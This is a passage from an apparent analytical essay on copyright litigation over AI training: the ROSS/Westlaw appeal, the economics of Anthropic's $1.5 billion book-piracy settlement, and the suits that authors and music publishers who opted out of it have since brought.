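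Alsup had dismissed a similar complaint. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books, and held that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, since a teacher cannot give one pupil the means to flood a market. The judges disagree about whether harm from non-infringing works counts. Alsup's position is more conventional, as copyright does not normally stop anyone from writing a rival romance. Chhabria answered that the developer had copied the original books to build the competing tool, so the effects of that copying were relevant. The US Copyright Office had taken a similar view in a report the month before, while conceding that this was "uncharted territory".

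Meta won because the thirteen authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution, and Chhabria stressed that he had not declared Meta's training lawful in general. Later plaintiffs can offer stronger evidence, such as the fine-tuning experiments by Chakrabarty and colleagues. But those experiments concern models tuned to a single writer, and a plaintiff suing over a general-purpose model would still have to show that its output reduces authors' sales.

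If Chhabria is right, buying a copy of a book pays for the right to read it, and a developer may need a separate licence to train on it. He did not think this would end AI development. He reasoned that if the technology is as valuable as the companies expect, they will find a way to pay.

*Kadrey* also complicates the other half of the argument. Meta had downloaded its books from pirate libraries too, but Chhabria refused to treat the downloading as a separate wrong. He judged it by its eventual purpose, training, and found it was fair use on the evidence before him. (He left open a claim that Meta had also shared pirated files with other users while downloading.) Alsup's approach makes piracy expensive and training on a bought copy free, whereas under Chhabria's the source of the copy matters much less, and the effect on the market may make training expensive whatever the source. The division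 into $20 for data and $3,089 for piracy therefore depends on one judge's ruling, which no appeals court reviewed because Anthropic settled.

### The ROSS ruling

The first US appeals court to decide a case about training ruled against the developer, and the case involved no pirate library. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Its search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. To train it, ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of the legal points in an opinion.

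In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

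ROSS had argued that its users never saw a headnote, because the headnotes served only to train the system. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), an analysis by an AI consultant, the court looked at the finished product rather than the training step. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a tool for the same purpose, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". The court distinguished this from Google's scanning of library books, because Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books. ROSS could also have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions, but it copied headnotes because they were quicker to use.

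The court distinguished the case from those about chatbots. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS's system "was not a generative AI", meaning that it returned existing passages and created no new expression. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* records that Bibas made the same reservation in 2025. The distinction helps companies like Anthropic, because Alsup found training transformative mainly because the models produce new text. The necessity point is also weaker against these companies, since ROSS had a free substitute for the headnotes but there is no large stock of recent fiction outside copyright.

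Lawyers expect plaintiffs in the pending AI suits to test the court's reasoning anyway, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, and the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). The ruling does not bind courts in California, where Anthropic and Meta were sued, but its method could still persuade them if a developer trains on a source in order to replace it. A company might buy a novelist's complete works for perhaps $20 a book, fine-tune a model on them and sell new novels in the same style. It would have pirated nothing, but a court that followed *ROSS* would still ask what the model was for.

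The comparison with ROSS is much weaker for a general-purpose model such as Claude, which has many uses besides writing novels. The $20 price is therefore more likely to hold for the broad training that Anthropic mainly does than for products aimed at the same customers as the books they were trained on.

### Material that nobody sells as a copy

Buy-and-scan also works only for material that someone will sell outright. Printed books are unusual because a large second-hand market sells them to anyone, without conditions and without the author's consent. That market also makes the $20 a poor measure of what rightsholders would accept. Authors earn royalties only on new copies, so a developer can build a library from second-hand books without paying any of the people who wrote them.

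The supply of copies is limited even for books. Because the scanning ruling covered a company that destroyed its own paper copy and kept one file, each developer has to find a copy for itself. Bestsellers are easy to find, but competing buyers could quickly drive up the price of a book with only a few surviving copies. *AI Firms Are Buying up Old Books, Then Scanning and Destroying Them* (Midlane, 2026) reports that the largest AI companies are already buying antiquarian books in bulk. E-books are a bigger problem because retailers commonly license them instead of selling them, and the licence may forbid copying.

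Subscription databases and newspaper archives can't be bought second-hand the way books can. A subscriber gets access under a contract, and the owner can ban AI training in that contract or refuse to deal with a rival. ROSS's employees, for example, tried to get into Westlaw through a law-firm investor's login and a student account, Brinsa recounts, and the appeals court held that conduct against the company. Material that anyone can read online isn't necessarily safe to use either. Reddit has sued Anthropic for allegedly training on its users' posts without permission, although any visitor can read them.

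Private data is even further from having a $20 price. Hospital patient notes and software companies' internal code have never been on sale, so a developer that wants them must negotiate with the holder. The holder can refuse, but a publisher can't effectively stop a developer from buying its books second-hand.

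## The case that $3,000 is too little for the infringement

Some rightsholders accept that Anthropic was paying for piracy but think it paid far too little. The $1.5 billion is about 2 percent of the statutory maximum of $72.4 billion. They object that a company that knowingly took millions of pirated books could settle for such a small share of what it might have owed.

### The objections and the court's answer

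Twenty objectors complained about the amount, according to the final approval order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They mainly argued that the Copyright Act allows much larger awards. One objector asked the judge to make the parties go to trial. Others wanted non-monetary remedies, such as the deletion of Anthropic's models or an end to training on scanned books, but Judge Martínez-Olguín held that these were outside the settlement's scope.

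She answered that the objectors had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial. A jury could have found for Anthropic and left the class with nothing, and even a win would have led to appeals. After years of delay, a judge might also have cut a verdict of many billions of dollars, because the constitutional guarantee of due process limits how far a penalty can exceed the wrong. She quoted an earlier ruling in a privacy case against Facebook, which noted that several courts had seen a "potential for a due process problem" when a large class seeks statutory damages.

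In one passage, Martínez-Olguín noted that $3,000 is four times $750, which she called the minimum for wilful infringement. Alsup, like the statute, had called it the minimum for ordinary infringement, and she quoted his wording elsewhere in the order. The arithmetic is the same either way, but her wording could suggest that $750 is the usual award for wilful piracy, when a jury that found wilfulness could have awarded up to 200 times as much.

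The Authors Guild's *Opting out of the Anthropic Settlement* defended the settlement on similar grounds when law firms began urging authors to leave it. It conceded that the amount "feels paltry in light of the gross theft" but called the firms' promises "a bit pie in the sky". It cited a study in which $3,000 per work was the second most common award, after $750, and the median in cases involving more than twelve works. By that measure, the settlement pays about as much per work as a typical winner gets, without the risk of losing.

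Anthropic was not a typical defendant, though. Few infringers take millions of books, and a penalty that would deter a small business may not deter a company worth $183 billion. But the Guild notes that awards per work tend to be lower when a case involves more than seven works, probably in part because judges and juries look at the total. At $3,000 per book, the total is $36,000 for a dozen books and $1.4 billion for the whole Works List.

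### The expected value of a trial

Whether the class should have taken the deal depends on what it could expect to win at trial. The table shows how likely each award would have to be for its expected value to equal the settlement, before legal costs.

| Award per work | Total for the Works List | Chance worth $3,109 per work |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $362 million | none, since even a certain award is worth less |
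| $3,000 | $1.4 billion | none, since even a certain award is worth less |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | 10% |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | 2% |

A 2 percent chance of the maximum damages would be worth as much as the settlement, so the objectors don't need to show that the maximum was likely. The evidence that Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann knew the libraries were pirated makes a 2 percent chance plausible.

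Suppose, for illustration, that a trial had a 20 percent chance of paying nothing, a 40 percent chance of paying $750 per work, a 30 percent chance of $3,000, an 8 percent chance of $30,000 and a 2 percent chance of $150,000. The average outcome would be $6,600 per work, more than twice the settlement's $3,109, so the objectors would be right about the average. But the Guild would be right about the typical result, because nine trials in ten would pay less than the settlement.

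The average depends mostly on the two largest awards, which courts would be most likely to cut. If courts reduced each to $10,000 per work, or $4.8 billion in total, the average would fall to $2,200 and the $3,000 settlement would be the better deal. The due process argument therefore matters more than the frequency of $750 awards. Anthropic's ability to pay matters for the same reason. It was still losing money when it settled and could not have paid $72.4 billion.

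The calculation also leaves out costs that only Anthropic would have borne. A defendant must usually post a bond or other security for the amount of a judgment to delay paying it during an appeal. If Anthropic could not have posted security for $14.5 billion, it might have had to settle or seek bankruptcy protection before an appeals court could correct any mistake in the verdict.

A pending claim of that size could also have frightened investors. Tamlin Bason, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said in City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic* that unresolved copyright suits are a central risk for AI companies going public because the possible losses are hard to quantify. Settling turns those losses into a known cost. Less than nine months after the settlement, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's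 *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. Its stock listing in November 2026 was worth another $81.3 billion, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The settlement cost about 1 percent of the combined $146.3 billion. Nobody can know how much Anthropic would have raised with a trial pending, but even a modest delay could have cost it more than $1.5 billion.

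Anthropic stood to lose more from a large verdict than the class could expect to collect, so it may have been willing to pay well above the class's expected award. The settlement could be fair to the class and still cheap for Anthropic. This is a better argument for the objectors than the statutory maximum, but it doesn't prove that the class's lawyers could have obtained more. Anthropic's petition to the Ninth Circuit was still pending, and if that court had decertified the class, most owners would probably never have sued.

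The $1.5 billion settlement strongly deters other companies from pirating books only if they expect rightsholders to find out. Buying seven million books would have cost about $140 million, so a developer that expected a similar settlement if caught would expect to save money by pirating as long as it put its chance of having to pay below about 9 percent. That threshold would be higher if the developer also counted the cost of scanning and the value of having a library years sooner.

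### The opt-outs' suits

By July 2026, about a third of the people who had opted out were suing Anthropic, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. They hope to win the larger awards in the table. Even if everyone who opted out on time won $150,000 per work, Anthropic would owe about $270 million for the 1,802 works involved, before legal fees, which is less than a fifth of the settlement.

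The plaintiffs in the first suit, *Carreyrou v. Anthropic*, criticise the settlement most directly. On 22 December 2025, John Carreyrou, a journalist who has won two Pulitzer Prizes, and five other authors sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity. Publishers Weekly's *Authors File New Lawsuit Against AI Companies Seeking More Money* reports their claim that the companies copied their books from pirate libraries, including LibGen, to train language models. They avoided a class action because they want a jury to set damages for each author separately. In their complaint, quoted in Levy's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*, they argue that AI companies should not be able to extinguish thousands of valuable claims "at bargain-basement rates". They want up to $150,000 per work from each company.

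Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a judge later ruled that the authors must sue the companies separately. The case against Anthropic, which the court now lists as *Cambronne v. Anthropic*, is proceeding alongside four related cases, including one brought by the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul.

Daniel Gilbert, co-author of the 2007 book *Hacking World of Warcraft*, filed his own suit against Anthropic in Massachusetts in May 2026, without a lawyer. PayAuthors' *An author who opted out of the Bartz settlement sues Anthropic* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks AI copyright suits, says he is suing over Anthropic downloading and keeping his book, "not for model training". He wants damages for wilful infringement, an injunction and the destruction of Anthropic's copies. Anthropic denies infringement and has asked the court to declare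 its use fair, so the case could produce a fair use ruling from a court outside California.

Gilbert also has an unusual financial reason to sue. Under the default split, the settlement would have paid him and his publisher, Wiley, about $1,560 each. His contract lets him keep the whole recovery if he asks Wiley to pursue an infringement and it declines, which he says Wiley did. Wiley later filed a claim in the settlement, but Gilbert's opt-out had already removed the book from the settlement for both of them. If the court reads the contract his way, an award of $3,000 would give him nearly twice what he gave up, and the minimum award of $750 would give him about half.

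The largest suit, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, is named after the British sociologist Tom Shakespeare. It began in June 2026 and now has 102 plaintiffs and covers 875 works. The plaintiffs are also suing Mann and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally. In their *Complaint for Damages Based on Copyright Infringement* (2026), they argue that each download was a separate infringement, complete when it happened, so later use for training cannot excuse it. They want up to $150,000 per work, or $131 million for all 875, compared with $2.7 million at the settlement rate. They also seek separate damages under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

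The *Shakespeare* plaintiffs also claim that Anthropic distributed their books as well as copying them, which Alsup did not decide. They base this claim on Anthropic's use of BitTorrent to download the libraries, because BitTorrent users typically send pieces of a file to each other while they download it. The claim gives the plaintiffs another way to win, and Anthropic may find distribution harder than copying to defend as a step towards training. Winning on both claims would not normally double the damages, because the law allows one statutory award per work however many times a defendant infringed it.

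The uploading claim also raises doubts about which claims Anthropic settled. The novelist Laura Esquivel had missed the opt-out deadline when she joined the suit, so at first she sued only over uploading. Her lawyers evidently thought the release did not cover it. If they are right, class members who accepted the settlement could bring the same claim. Their reading seems doubtful, since Alsup described the release as covering claims "broadly related to past AI inputs", including piracy. The judge has since let Esquivel opt out, so her case no longer depends on whether the release covers uploading.

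### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic argues that the *Shakespeare* plaintiffs have identified "no work, no recipient, and no completed transfer", according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026). It says that any uploading was automatic and that it sent at most pieces of files. It also says that eight of the works are still in the settlement and that 67 are registered in someone else's name. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants to delay the search for evidence of uploading, a search that would require reconstructing network activity from 2021 and 2022 and tracing unknown BitTorrent users.

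A more general defence is that the opt-outs sued too late. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports Anthropic's argument that a three-year time limit bars their amended claims. If the three years began when Anthropic downloaded the LibGen books in June 2021, the time to sue over those books ran out two months before Bartz and the other writers filed their class action. The same argument might have threatened the class's claims, and the 2 percent comparison leaves out that risk.

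The *Shakespeare* plaintiffs reply that the limitations period starts only when an owner discovers the infringement, or should have. Many authors could hardly have known which files Anthropic had taken until the *Bartz* case revealed it. A class action can also pause the limitations period for the people it covers, but Anthropic says *Bartz* did not pause it for claims over uploading or the central library, because the *Bartz* complaint did not include those claims.

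No court has ruled on these defences. The schedules in the table come from PayAuthors' *Joint filing*, *Magistrate judge sets a schedule in an opt-out author's solo suit* and *Judge Pitts sets the schedule in the opt-out authors' BitTorrent suit* (all 2026).

| Suit | Next main step | Later dates |
|---|---|---|
| *Carreyrou* (now *Cambronne*) | hearing on Anthropic's motion to dismiss, 17 December 2026 | private mediation by 14 June 2027 |
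| *Gilbert* | exchange of evidence, apart from experts', until 14 June 2027 | motions to decide the case without a trial due 26 November 2027 |
| *Shakespeare* | hearing on Anthropic's motion to dismiss, 17 December 2026 | exchange of factual evidence ends 30 June 2027; conference to set a trial date, 28 March 2028 |

The mediation is a routine step in the San Francisco court and doesn't mean that a settlement is near.

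Plaintiffs who opt out and win may still receive no more than the settlement pays. The Authors Guild reports that most of the law firms recruiting opt-outs ask for 30 or 35 percent of any award, and that expenses of perhaps $1 million or more are also deducted. If the *Shakespeare* plaintiffs shared $1 million of expenses across 875 works, they would need an award of about $6,100 to $6,600 per work to match the $3,127 the settlement pays after fees. That is roughly twice the median award in the Guild's study, and the calculation assumes they are certain to win.

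### The figure in later cases

None of these suits has yet produced an award or a settlement, so none has set $3,000 as the price of pirating a book. The *Carreyrou* complaint, which was also filed against OpenAI, Meta and other developers, cites the figure only as an example of a price that is too low. ClaimsHero, the law firm that recruited the plaintiffs, has advertised damages of up to $750,000 per work. Writer Beware compares that sum to misleading calorie labels because it assumes the maximum award from each of five companies. The Guild thinks Anthropic is very unlikely to settle with opt-outs for more per work than it paid the class. The opt-outs can therefore argue that the settlement figure is a minimum, while Anthropic can treat it as a maximum.

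The largest claim comes from the music industry. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over about 500 works. After Alsup's rulings revealed that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, they asked to add piracy claims. The judge in their case refused in October 2025, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). In January 2026 they filed a second suit, which also names Amodei and Mann. They allege that the defendants took books of lyrics and sheet music from LibGen and PiLiMi, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026).

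Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in November 2026 a judge dismissed claims in the second suit but allowed the publishers to try again. The main piracy claim against Anthropic probably survives, because PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) reports that only Amodei had challenged it, and only as it applied to him. Anthropic had challenged the claims about Claude's output and the removal of copyright information.

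The publishers are seeking more than $3 billion for over 20,000 songs, based on the statutory maximum of $150,000 per song. At the settlement's rate, 20,000 songs would come to about $62 million. The total also depends on whether each song counts as a separate work. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so Anthropic could argue that the publishers should get only one award for a pirated songbook, which may contain dozens of songs. Courts disagree about how that rule applies to songs that are also sold separately.
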